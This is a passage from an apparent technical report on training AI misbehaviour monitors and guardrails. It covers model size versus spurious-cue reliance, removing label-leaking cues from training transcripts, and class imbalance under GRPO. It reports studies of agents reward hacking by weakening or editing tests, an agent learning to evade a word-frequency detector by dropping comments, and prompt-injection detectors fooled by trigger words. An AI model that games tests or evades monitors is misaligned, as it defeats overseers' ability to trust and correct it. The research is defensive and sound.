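The difference from *CoT-Guard* may come from reinforcement learning or from what was tested. The SFT-only score of 33.7 in *CoT-Guard* is consistent with the first explanation, but *CoT-Guard* tested only hidden objectives in code, whereas Yang, Hu and colleagues tested transfer between quite different kinds of misbehaviour. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared SFT with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct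 on the same data. The preference-trained monitor did better than the SFT version in most conditions, and it beat all the other monitors, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-Nano, on six of eight types of misleading hint.

Making a guardrail larger often adds little once training is good. *UniGuard* (2026) trained guardrails with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4B version was slightly better than the 0.6B version on two benchmarks and about equal on a third, and the 8B version did not consistently beat the 4B one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that smaller guardrails were more accurate in two families. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% at 2B and 54.7% at 9B, and Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% at 1B and 48.4% at 8B. A guardrail's accuracy could be lower because it relies on cues, because its threshold is badly placed, or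 for some other reason.

### When larger models resist cues

The clearest case for larger models comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). They fine-tuned models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, when two sentences share many words, one usually follows from the other, so word overlap helps predict the answer. The test set, HANS, breaks this correlation. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although it contains every word of the second sentence.

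BERT, an early language model, scored 62.5% on HANS with 110 million parameters and 71.4% with 340 million. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1% in its smaller version and 77.1% in its larger one. On a second test, where swapping words changes a sentence's meaning, the larger BERT scored 4 points higher than the smaller one, but the larger RoBERTa scored 3 points lower.

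Tu and colleagues traced the robustness to a small number of counterexamples. In 727 of the 393,000 training examples (about 0.2%), the two sentences had complete word overlap but the second did not follow from the first. When the researchers removed enough high-overlap counterexamples, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS, and the largest RoBERTa did only slightly better. Larger models seem to make better use of counterexamples, but they still need some in the training data.

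Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, looked at a wider range of models. They measured error on the worst group, the combination of label and cue where a model does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. With ordinary training, larger pretrained models did better on the bird dataset Waterbirds and on the sentence task, and about the same on photos of faces. Size made no difference for models trained from scratch. Even on Waterbirds the benefit is not reliable, because *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that enlarging ordinary classifiers did not help there.

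### When larger models rely on them more

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the opposite in image classifiers. On photos where hair colour correlated with gender, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the group it classified worst. Overparameterised networks, which were wide enough to fit every training example, had errors above 60% on their worst group, although their average error was lower.

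The disagreement with Pham and colleagues comes largely from the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally. With this weighting, a small network that follows the cue incurs a high loss on the exceptions and has to learn the real feature. A large network can memorise the exceptions and use the cue for everything else. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size.

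In one simulation, the cue matched the label in 90% of examples, the same share as in the "clean up" data. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models had about 55%. When the researchers balanced the groups, the large models did better than all the small ones. The harm therefore depends on the data as well as on model size.

This experiment probably doesn't help anyone choose between a 4B and a 32B monitor. With 10,000 labelled transcripts, both are probably large enough to memorise the exceptions under SFT, so both would be overparameterised. In addition, GRPO trains on sampled rollouts and their rewards, and none of these studies tested whether it leads to the same kind of memorisation.

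In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models, which are closer in size to today's monitors, on reviews and comments with planted cues. In one dataset of Yelp reviews, the word "honestly" never appeared in one-star reviews, always appeared in five-star reviews, and grew steadily more common in between. They tested the models once with this pattern and once with it reversed. The table gives macro F1, which averages performance over the classes, so a large fall when the pattern is reversed means strong reliance on the cue.

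| Data and cue | Llama 2 7B: same → reversed | Llama 2 13B: same → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 0.514 → 0.472 | 0.723 → 0.161 |
| Yelp, formal or casual style | 0.648 → 0.618 | 0.517 → 0.417 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 0.761 → 0.442 | 0.675 → 0.565 |
| Emotions, synonyms of "honestly" | 0.656 → 0.572 | 0.752 → 0.730 |

The 13B model relied more on all five cues in the Yelp data, but less on three of the five in the emotion data. The first row shows why accuracy needs to be held constant. The 13B model looks much better until the cue is reversed, so part of its lead on the ordinary test must have come from the cue.

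Larger models can also pick up a cue from a prompt without any training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put four worked examples in a prompt and added a trigger, such as the word "movie", to every example with one label. They then added the trigger to test sentences with the other label. On a movie-review task, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for OPT-1.3B and 20.6 points for OPT-13B.

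The pattern has exceptions. On product reviews with a trigger sentence, OPT-13B lost 34.6 points and OPT-1.3B lost 49.8. The smallest model, GPT2-base, lost only 0.2 points on movie reviews with the trigger word, but it started at 50.2% on a two-way task, about what guessing would score. A model that has learned nothing from the examples can't show reliance on the cue. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the same effect on a task about bets, where small models answered almost at random and larger ones followed the misleading pattern and were consistently wrong.

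### Cues in guards and judges

Recent work on guard models suggests that training data can matter more than size. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) inserted refusal phrases into chatbot responses and measured nine guards' vulnerability to them. A 7B guard was more vulnerable (59.4%) than the 1B Llama Guard 3 (39.1%). Theguards whose known training data had an imbalance involving refusals were the most vulnerable group overall, and two guards derived from another dataset, Aegis2, were consistently less sensitive.

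*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards with 1 to 2 billion parameters changed their safety scores when text was paraphrased, much as larger guards did. Training for consistency helped both. The guards differ in much besides size, so this comparison doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

Among judges that compare an answer with a reference solution, the tendency to fall for shortcuts varies even less regularly with size. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on answers with no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution". The 0.5B model wrongly accepted these answers least often, but it was a poor judge because it barely agreed with human verdicts. The rate of wrong acceptances rose at 1.5B to 3B, fell at 7B to 14B and rose again at the largest sizes. After SFT with suitable negative examples, both a 7B and a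 32B judge accepted almost none of the empty answers.

The conflict makes more sense if larger models are better both at reading the content and at detecting regularities that happen to predict the label. Better reading can take a larger model past the break-even point, where following the cue no longer helps. But the larger model may also pick up the cue faster, and Yang and colleagues' tool-using agent learned its shortcut on the task where it was improving. It is still unknown which effect is stronger in a monitor trained by reinforcement learning.

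### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs one model family at several sizes, say 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B, trained on the same transcripts with the same reward. The developer plants a cue such as "clean up" in the transcripts and varies how often it matches the label, for example 100%, 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The 50% setting is the control, because the cue then carries no information about the label.

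To run the paired test on each trained monitor, the developer inserts the phrase into benign transcripts, removes it from transcripts that show misbehavior, and measures how often the verdict flips in each case. The developer then subtracts the control monitor's flip rates to find how much of the flipping came from training on the cue.

The developer should compare small and large monitors at equal accuracy, by saving each one at many points in training and choosing the versions that score, say, 80% on a test where the phrase is uninformative. If the test kept the correlation from training, a monitor that follows the phrase would look more accurate than it is. If inserting the phrase flips 30% of benign verdicts for the matched 1.7B monitor and 10% for the 8B one, the small model relies more on the phrase even at equal accuracy. If both figures are 20%, the two models rely on it equally,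 and the small model's problem is that it is weaker at detection.

Training settings can distort a comparison between model sizes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used identical GRPO settings for agents at 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, with several random seeds, which is a good template. However, the best settings may differ by size. *DynaGuard* (2025) searched for the best learning rate for each of its guard models, and the rate it chose was thirty times smaller at 8B than at 1.7B. A fair test would give every size the same tuning budget and also report a run with shared settings.

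The method of updating the model should also be the same at every size. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) used LoRA in the SFT stage only for models of 8B and above. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. If a study of cues did the same, a difference between its 4B and 8B models could come from LoRA rather than from their size.

The compute required is manageable. *MobileGrail* (2026) trained guardrails of about 2B parameters for phone agents with GRPO on eight GPUs, at about 7 minutes per update. The tool-use experiment needed 30 steps to produce a shortcut, which would take 3.5 hours at that speed. Four sizes, four levels of correlation and three seeds make 48 runs, which would take about a week on one eight-GPU machine if every run took as long as a 2B run. The larger models and long agent transcripts would increase that, perhaps to several weeks.

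### What a builder can decide now

A 4B model is a reasonable starting point for a narrow monitoring job. *CoT-Guard* shows that a model of this size can outperform a much more general one on new hidden objectives, and StepGuard, also 4B, matched GPT-5.4's accuracy on agent benchmarks. Going below 1B to save money is harder to justify for long transcripts, even though the smallest *UniGuard* model did well. If a reasoning version of the base model exists, it is worth testing before a larger model.

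Before training, the builder should read the monitor's rationales for a few dozen misses. If they repeatedly describe the misbehaviour but excuse it as part of the task, the training data need more pairs of transcripts that contain the same action, requested in one but not the other. If the rationales never mention the misbehaviour, a larger model or shorter transcripts may help more.

When the budget allows either more parameters or better examples, I would not assume that the parameters are the safer purchase.

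Transcripts that break a suspected correlation are useful for monitors of every size. Hard samples gave *CoT-Guard* gains of more than 20 points, and the larger BERT and RoBERTa models lost most of their robustness without the counterexamples.

The builder can also train two neighbouring sizes on the same data and run the paired cue test on both. If the smaller monitor catches about as much and its verdicts change no more often when the cue changes, the larger one isn't worth its running cost. The builder should choose the checkpoint using transcripts that break the cue, because ordinary validation accuracy can level off while the monitor is still improving on those transcripts. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, validation accuracy stopped improving after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on the counterexamples kept rising until about the tenth. If a small monitor scores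 near zero on some kind of misbehaviour, as *CoT-Guard* did on edge cases, a stronger model can check those transcripts.

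## Building training transcripts in which cues do not give away the label

Before training a monitor of any size, the developer should check the training data for cues that give away the label. This involves deciding what the label means, listing possible cues, measuring how well they predict the label, changing the data to remove that correlation, and measuring again. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from classifiers and prompted judges, not from monitors trained by reinforcement learning.

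### Deciding what the label means

Suppose a coding agent tries to delete audit records without permission and the system blocks the command. The records are intact, but the agent did what the developer wants to catch. Before anyone labels transcripts, the developer has to decide whether a blocked attempt like this counts as misbehaviour.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, compared two ways of labelling cheating. They collected 173,561 transcripts of Qwen3-8B, an open model, solving programming problems, and identified the ones in which it cheated, for example by weakening the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Under their attempt label, all of these transcripts count as misbehaviour. Under their success label, a transcript counts only if the model cheated and its program then passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. They trained the same detectors on each label.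 Some detectors read the final code, and others were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

The table gives AUROC on problems where the agent could edit the tests.

| Detector | Finding attempts, trained on attempts | Finding attempts, trained on successes | Finding successes, trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.946 | 0.331 | 0.789 |
| CodeBERT, a small language model | 0.981 | 0.252 | 0.737 |
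| Probe on activations while the agent writes code | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Probe on activations after a question about honesty | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector rated cheating as less suspicious than honest work. In the training data for these problems, the agent cheated in 11,003 transcripts but the cheating succeeded in only 294, so the success label marked the other 10,709 as benign. With 294 positives under either label, probes on the agent's coding activations scored 0.94 when trained on attempts and 0.44 when trained on successes, so a shortage of positive examples does not explain the result. The difference was much smaller on problems with read-only tests, where most cheating succeeded.

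A reward based on the success label would penalise a monitor for flagging the blocked deletion, so labelling by attempt is safer. Prompt injection needs more care, because the failed attempt may be the attacker's. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) has a separate class for transcripts in which the agent read an injected instruction and refused it. The agent did nothing wrong in these, so a misbehaviour monitor should learn to classify them as benign.

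Labelling can also create a cue. Jiang and colleagues at first sent a transcript to their judge model only if the solution was long enough and either the program passed the visible tests or the agent had changed them. When they checked 1,000 skipped transcripts, they found cheating in 104. In 99 of those, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution. The first set of labels therefore made a very short submission a cue for "benign". Judging the skipped transcripts added 8,413 cases of cheating to the dataset.

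### Finding the cues with a shallow classifier

Keywords, length, layout, attack templates and data sources are the obvious candidates for the list of cues. Comparing word frequencies can reveal others. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) ranked words by frequency in prompt-injection attacks and in ordinary prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three human raters then removed words unrelated to attacks. A developer checking training data should keep the removed words on the list, because an irrelevant word that predicts the label is the clearest kind of cue.

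To measure how much the listed features give away, the developer trains a deliberately shallow classifier:

1. For each transcript, compute its length, the number of turns, the average length of commands, the number of empty fields and code blocks, how often each tool name occurs, and how often each word occurs.
2. Train a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, on each group of features and on all of them together.
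3. Compute the AUROC on transcripts kept out of training.
4. Remove one feature at a time to find out which ones matter.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies the last step to TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark. Six features of an answer's wording and length predicted, with an AUROC of 0.715, whether the answer was true. Removing the count of negations lowered the AUROC to 0.641, while removing any other feature lowered it by at most 0.025.

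Surface features of agent transcripts can give away the label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined 576 transcripts from LinuxArena, a benchmark of agents working in live software environments. Attacks had shorter shell commands on average, and command length alone gave an AUROC of 0.910. A classifier based on short strings of characters reached 0.934 on environments left out of its training.

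A cue's high score means that a monitor could earn reward by following it, but a given monitor may not do so. LinuxArena includes suspicion scores from a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. Among transcripts with similar command lengths, the monitor's AUROC was still 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, so it was using something other than command length.

An AUROC far below 0.5 also indicates a cue. On Jiang and colleagues' problems with editable tests, the length of the agent's last turn had an AUROC of 0.216 for cheating. Ranking shorter turns higher gives 0.784, so a short last turn was a fairly good sign of cheating.

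The developer should also break the result down by type of misbehaviour. A surface classifier caught 55.4% of the successful attacks in Pinjari and Saint-Germain's dataset. It caught 88.0% of those in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent returned to the user's task after one or two bad steps. A monitor trained on this data could catch most of the first group from surface features.

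### Random splits and task-disjoint splits

A shallow classifier's score also depends on how the developer splits the data into training and test sets. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained a detector based on small neural networks to recognise sessions in which an attacker had altered an agent's tool inputs or outputs. The main dataset covered 80 tasks. One version of the detector used only tool names, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of each response. Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random split, which can put sessions from the same task in both sets, and 0.640 when no task appeared in both.

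This causes the 25.8-point inflation that the paper reports for random splits. That figure is for surface features, and it is imprecise because the score on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.11 over three training runs. For a version that used the text of the arguments and responses, the gap was 10.1 points (0.992 against 0.891).

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found a similar drop on AgentDojo-Traj, a dataset of individual agent steps, using a lookup table that gives each tool's most common label. Its F1, a score that combines precision and the true-positive rate, fell from 0.901 to 0.495 when they tested it on a domain left out of training. Only 17.3% of steps used a tool that also occurs in another domain, so the table usually had no label for the tool.

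I would run both splits. The random split better matches training, where the monitor repeatedly sees the same tasks and tools and can earn reward by memorising them. The task-disjoint split measures how much of what it memorises would help on new tasks.

### Adding benign transcripts that contain "clean up"

In the running example, the phrase "clean up" alone has an AUROC of 0.90, because it occurs in 450 of the 500 misbehaving transcripts and only 50 of the 500 benign ones. The obvious fix is to add 400 benign transcripts that contain the phrase, such as sessions where the user asks the agent to clean up a folder and the agent deletes only the files the user named. The phrase then occurs in 450 transcripts of each class, so a training transcript that contains it is equally likely to be misbehaving or benign.

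But the AUROC is still 0.70. Of the 500 transcripts without the phrase, 450 are benign, so a monitor can use its absence as a cue for "benign". To remove that cue as well, the developer has to add 400 misbehaving transcripts without the phrase.

| Training data | Misbehaving, with phrase | Benign, with phrase | AUROC of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450/500 | 50/500 | 0.90 |
| After adding 400 benign with the phrase | 450/500 | 450/900 | 0.70 |
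| After also adding 400 misbehaving without it | 450/900 | 450/900 | 0.50 |

With the first addition alone, a monitor that follows the phrase is right on 900 of 1,400 transcripts (64%), so one that reads carefully and is right 80% of the time now earns more reward. But a monitor that always answers "benign" is also right on 900, which is another reason to add the misbehaving transcripts.

### Detectors that flag the word "ignore"

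The added benign transcripts are hard negatives, meaning benign examples that superficially resemble misbehaviour. Hard samples raised CoT-Guard's score by more than 20 points, but work on prompt-injection detectors since 2024 shows that this kind of fix may not carry over to new data, although those detectors read a single prompt rather than a transcript.

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject from 113 trigger words such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one of the words, a third with two and a third with three, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In a typical harmless use, someone asks whether to ignore a warning in their code. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged 99.1% of the prompts, and ProtectAI's detector flagged 43.4%.

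The researchers then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, and tested it for biases on every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged showed a bias. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

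| Training data | False alarms on NotInject | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| Plus attacks in more formats, such as emails and tables | 35.7% | 24.1% |
| Plus harmless prompts with the flagged tokens | 12.7% | 22.6% |

Adding only attacks raised the false-alarm rate, while adding the harmless prompts lowered both error rates. A general-purpose method for reducing shortcuts, used instead of the new prompts, achieved a similar false-alarm rate of 13.3% but missed 34.5% of attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair data and the test, so some of the improvement may come from the detector recognising that model's style.

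*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) later tested InjecGuard on prompts for six kinds of application, such as shopping and travel assistants. The test used 641 attacks, in which GPT-4o had reworded the instructions to avoid common trigger words, and 171 harmless prompts that included trigger words from NotInject. For five of the six applications, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts. For the sixth, Python questions, it missed 36% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless prompts.

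A detector that guessed would be right about half the time, so errors on nearly every prompt suggest that it follows a consistent rule. Flagging prompts that contain trigger words would produce this pattern, because the test puts those words in the harmless prompts and removes them from the attacks. But the same detector had correctly passed 87% of the NotInject prompts, so another team should repeat the test to check such an extreme result.

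Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors on their own kind of data, one for each of three applications. These missed at most 0.15% of the attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of the harmless prompts. But on NotInject, their CaptureGuard wrongly flagged 21% of prompts, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard. Each detector did best on a test built the same way as its training data. A developer who writes hard negatives with one model should therefore test the monitor on hard negatives from another source.

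### Edited pairs, matched lengths and shared sources

A minimally edited pair consists of two transcripts that differ only in what decides the label. For example, the agent deletes the same three log files in both transcripts, but the user asks for the deletion in only one. Length, tools and the agent's wording are identical, so the monitor has to compare the action with the request. A second kind of pair keeps the label and changes the cue, for example by replacing "clean up" with "tidy".

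Some datasets already contain nearly identical examples with different labels. In AgentHarm-Traj, a dataset of agent steps, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups in which the same tool call with the same arguments was safe in one context and unsafe in another. TS-Guard, a model that checks steps before the agent executes them, gave the unsafe cases an average risk score of 0.922 and the safe ones 0.413, a difference that the tool call alone cannot explain.

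Editing can introduce new cues. If a language model writes the benign half of every pair and the misbehaving half is original, the model's style predicts the label. The developer can avoid this by having the model rewrite both halves, and can check for remaining cues by training the shallow classifier to tell edited transcripts from originals.

An edit can also change the evidence by accident. The same researchers edited 64 steps from AgentDojo-Traj and measured how often Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked each version. Renaming the tag around injected content lowered the share of blocked steps by 8.3 points, and replacing tool names with meaningless ones raised it by 11.5 points. Both effects remained after subtracting the effect of a placebo edit that changed only blank space. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions barely changed. But the new tag also made it clearer that the content came from an untrusted source,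 and no one did a blind check of whether the edited steps still deserved their labels.

Rewording is useful when a single script generated all the misbehaviour. A language model can reword the agent's messages in both classes while leaving commands and results unchanged. To control for length, the developer can group transcripts into length bands and keep equal numbers of each class in every band. Balancing one measure of length may not be enough. In a subset of the LinuxArena data, the number of actions and the average command length both predicted the label well (AUROC 0.947 and 0.905).

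Each source of transcripts should supply both classes. In Zavrak's main dataset, eight models produced the benign sessions but only one of them produced the attacked sessions, so a detector could partly learn to recognise that model's writing. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by running one model on the same problems with the same prompt, then sorting the transcripts into honest and cheating. The prompt told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", but this phrase didn't give away the label because it appeared in both classes.

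Encouraging cheating may be needed to get enough examples of it. When the researchers removed the sentences that allowed cheating, only 37 of 4,000 transcripts on problems with read-only tests contained cheating. Probes trained on the transcripts where cheating was encouraged caught 70% to 86% of these 37 cases, at a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on the main test set. This result is promising for this way of collecting data, though 37 cases is a small sample.

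### The agent's reasoning as a cue

An agent's reasoning can be the best evidence of misbehaviour, but it can also contain phrases that are there only because of how the data was collected. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge relies on this reasoning. They asked agents to pass the tests for command-line tasks without solving the tasks as intended, and collected 3,632 successful hacks. GPT-5.4 scored three versions of each hack for suspiciousness, along with 2,352 ordinary solutions.

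| What the judge could read in the hacking transcripts | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, actions and results | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same, with mentions of hacking rewritten | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Actions and results only | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The fall from 0.82 to 0.44 overstates the effect of removing the reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that the first version still contained the prompt that asked the agent to hack. A word-count classifier that read only the first two actions of such transcripts had an AUROC of about 0.97. The other two versions left the prompt out, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.44 is a better estimate of the effect of removing the reasoning. The rewritten version still contained references to the hacking assignment, which a language model flagged in 34.3% of those transcripts.

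The ordinary solutions received the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that Bercovich and colleagues edited only the hacks. Editing only the hacks is acceptable for testing a fixed judge, but training on the resulting transcripts would teach a monitor that missing reasoning means misbehaviour. A developer who removes reasoning from training transcripts should therefore remove it from both the hacks and the ordinary solutions.

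Labeling transcripts by whether a hack succeeded also makes a judge's scores hard to interpret. Belenky and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to agents that received the hacking prompt but did not succeed in hacking, compared with 0.05 for agents that never received it. The judge may have been reacting to the agents' mentions of the instruction to hack. But about half of the first group (1,212 of 2,376) earned no reward, and some of those agents may have tried to hack and failed, which would make their high scores correct. Labeling transcripts by whether the agent attempted a hack would separate the two explanations.

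A developer should keep the sentence "I'll print the expected output so the test passes" because it is evidence of cheating, but remove a reference to being a "red team" agent because it comes from the data collection. Removing all the reasoning also removes real evidence. Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector on full transcripts and got an AUROC of 0.947, which fell to 0.621 when they removed the reasoning at test time. A detector trained without any reasoning reached 0.763, so it learned more about actions, but not enough to make up for the missing reasoning. A developer who expects agents to hide their reasoning could train the monitor on each transcript both with and without reasoning, though the researchers did not test this.

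### Measuring again

After these changes, the developer retrains the shallow classifier from scratch on the new data. There is no agreed score at which the data are safe, but the developer can compare the result with the same classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels, which shows how far from 0.5 the AUROC can land by chance. If length or layout still predicts the label beyond that range, some part of the matching has failed.

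Developers need to use more judgement with words and tool names, because some of them are evidence. The command that deletes a file will predict covert deletion in any realistic dataset, and forcing its AUROC down to 0.5 would remove useful evidence. The developer should instead add authorised deletions until the command alone is not enough to determine the label, and accept that it will still predict the label to some extent.

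A word that predicts the label well can stop doing so if the agent learns to avoid it. Jiang and colleagues used their word-frequency detector as a penalty while training the coding agent by reinforcement learning. The detector's AUROC on the agent's passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Of 344 cheating programs, 339 scored below the detector's threshold, and most of these no longer contained comments. A penalty based on 22 features of the code and tests remained effective over the same 240 training steps. If developers plan to use a monitor's verdicts to train agents, its training data should include misbehaviour with the comments and telltale words removed, alongside benign code edited in the same way.

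## Keeping the monitor from always giving the common verdict

If misbehaviour is rare in the training data, a monitor that answers "benign" every time is almost always right. In base-rate collapse, a monitor drifts towards this constant answer during training. This can happen even if the developer has removed every shortcut cue from the transcripts, because a constant answer doesn't depend on their content.

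### Why the constant answer earns more

Suppose 2% of the training transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A monitor that always answers "benign" earns 0.98 on average. A useful monitor, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, earns less:

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.947

A flag raises the expected reward only if the transcript is more likely to be misbehaving than benign. Over 10,000 transcripts, the useful monitor gains 160 points by flagging misbehaving transcripts and loses 490 by flagging benign ones. At a true-positive rate of 80%, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 1.6% for it to score higher than a monitor that always answers "benign".

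Averaging the reward within each class, and then across the two classes, reverses the ranking of the constant answer and the useful monitor. The constant answer gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and the useful monitor gets (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875.

Language models trained without reinforcement learning also have trouble with rare outcomes. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) reports that models trained on heavily imbalanced prediction tasks usually reached very high accuracy but a rather low AUROC. In one of these tasks, 5% of the training examples were positive. A low AUROC means the model ranks examples poorly, which moving the decision threshold cannot fix. To address this, the researchers used focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.

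### How GRPO drifts towards it

GRPO compares rollouts on the same transcript, not the two averages above. If that transcript contains misbehaviour, the rollouts that flag it get the positive advantage, so no single group of rollouts favours the constant answer.

The drift towards the common verdict can come from parameters that all transcripts share. An update that makes "benign" more likely on one transcript also makes it somewhat more likely on others, especially while the monitor is still bad at telling the classes apart. The group of rollouts on one transcript pushes the monitor towards the right verdict with a strength of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of those rollouts that are right. If a useful monitor flags each misbehaving transcript in 80% of its rollouts and each benign one in 5%, each misbehaving transcript pushes towards "misbehaviour" with a strength of 0.40, and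 each benign one pushes towards "benign" with a strength of 0.22. Over 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them misbehaving, that adds up to 8 towards "misbehaviour" and 214 towards "benign".

This calculation gives only the direction of the drift. A monitor that separates the classes well can resist the drift, because a parameter that responds only to covert deletion gets its updates mainly from misbehaving transcripts.

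Once the monitor rarely flags anything, GRPO also has little signal for correcting it. Suppose the monitor flags a misbehaving transcript only 1% of the time. With eight rollouts per group, 92% of the groups for misbehaving transcripts then contain no flag. Every rollout in such a group gets the same reward, so the group produces no update. Benign groups in which all eight rollouts are right produce no update either, so the monitor barely changes. Small batches make this worse because, at a 2% base rate, 72% of batches of 16 transcripts contain no misbehaviour.

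*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of groups whose rewards are all the same. In its experiments training models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, 28–45% of training batches gave no useful update, although loss and accuracy looked normal. Across 245 training configurations, the share of same-reward groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

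Their remedy adds made-up reward values to such a group when computing its mean and standard deviation, so that the real rollouts get non-zero advantages. This raised accuracy on maths by 4 to 6 points. On unbalanced data, it would risk teaching a monitor to always answer "benign". When all the rollouts in a benign group are right, the added values are lower than the real rewards, so every "benign" verdict gets a positive advantage. This could happen often, because at a 2% base rate there are 49 benign transcripts for each misbehaving one.

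### Balancing the batches or the weights

The simplest remedy is to draw equal numbers of misbehaving and benign transcripts for each batch. Always giving the same verdict then gets an average reward of 0.5, while the useful monitor gets 0.875. By the same formula, the pushes over 1,000 transcripts become 200 towards "misbehaviour" and 109 towards "benign", so this monitor would start to flag more transcripts.

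Repeating misbehaving transcripts to balance the training data may cause the monitor to memorise them. With 200 misbehaving transcripts and 9,800 benign ones, each misbehaving transcript appears 49 times for every pass through the benign ones. New misbehaving transcripts are therefore more useful than further copies.

A developer can also keep the natural mix and average the reward by class. At a 2% base rate, this means multiplying the reward by 25 on misbehaving transcripts and by about 0.51 on benign ones. Standard GRPO cancels these multipliers when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the developer has to apply them after this division.

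Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard, the 4-billion-parameter agent monitor, with Balance-GRPO, which multiplies each advantage, once computed, by two factors. One is larger for the class with fewer examples in the batch, and the other is larger for the class on which the monitor is currently less accurate. The second factor matters because a monitor can lean towards either verdict, and StepGuard leaned towards "unsafe" after supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions differed by 13.0 points with ordinary GRPO and 8.0 points with Balance-GRPO. When the monitor guarded a working agent, the agent completed up to 6.7 points more of its tasks, but attacks succeeded 0.3 points more often.

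This is the most direct evidence for an agent monitor, but it concerns a monitor that moderately favored one verdict, not one that had fully collapsed into always giving it. Weighting doesn't help in a full collapse, because an advantage of zero multiplied by 25 is still zero. The same kind of class weight could be added to graded rewards, such as the partial credit that *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent guard for naming violated rules.

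### Penalising missed cases more heavily

Another option is to penalize misses more than false alarms. At a 2% base rate, an extra penalty of 1 per miss is too small, because a monitor that always gives the common verdict still earns 0.96, while the useful monitor earns 0.943. The useful monitor earns more only if the extra penalty exceeds about 2.06.

Under standard GRPO, even a large penalty has no effect if the reward depends only on the verdict, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty. A penalty can have an effect if the reward has more than two levels, or if the developer doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation.

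Both conditions hold in the work of Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*. Their guardrails read a patient's profile and a proposed prescription, return a safe-or-unsafe verdict, and mark which of 17 risk categories apply. The reward combines several parts:

- A correct verdict earns 0.5.
- Marking the right risk categories earns up to 2.0, cut to a quarter if the verdict is wrong.
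- Calling an unsafe prescription safe costs 1.0.
- Each wrongly marked category costs 0.3.
- A verdict that contradicts the marked categories costs another 0.3.

The reward also includes small bonuses and a penalty of up to 0.1 for excessive length. The researchers normalize rewards using the standard deviation of the whole batch, so larger penalties produce larger updates. They added the penalties for missed cases and wrongly marked categories after a first run in which the model caught fewer unsafe cases and marked too many categories.

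The researchers applied this training to 12 models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. After this training, ten of the models caught a larger share of unsafe prescriptions, but seven raised more false alarms.

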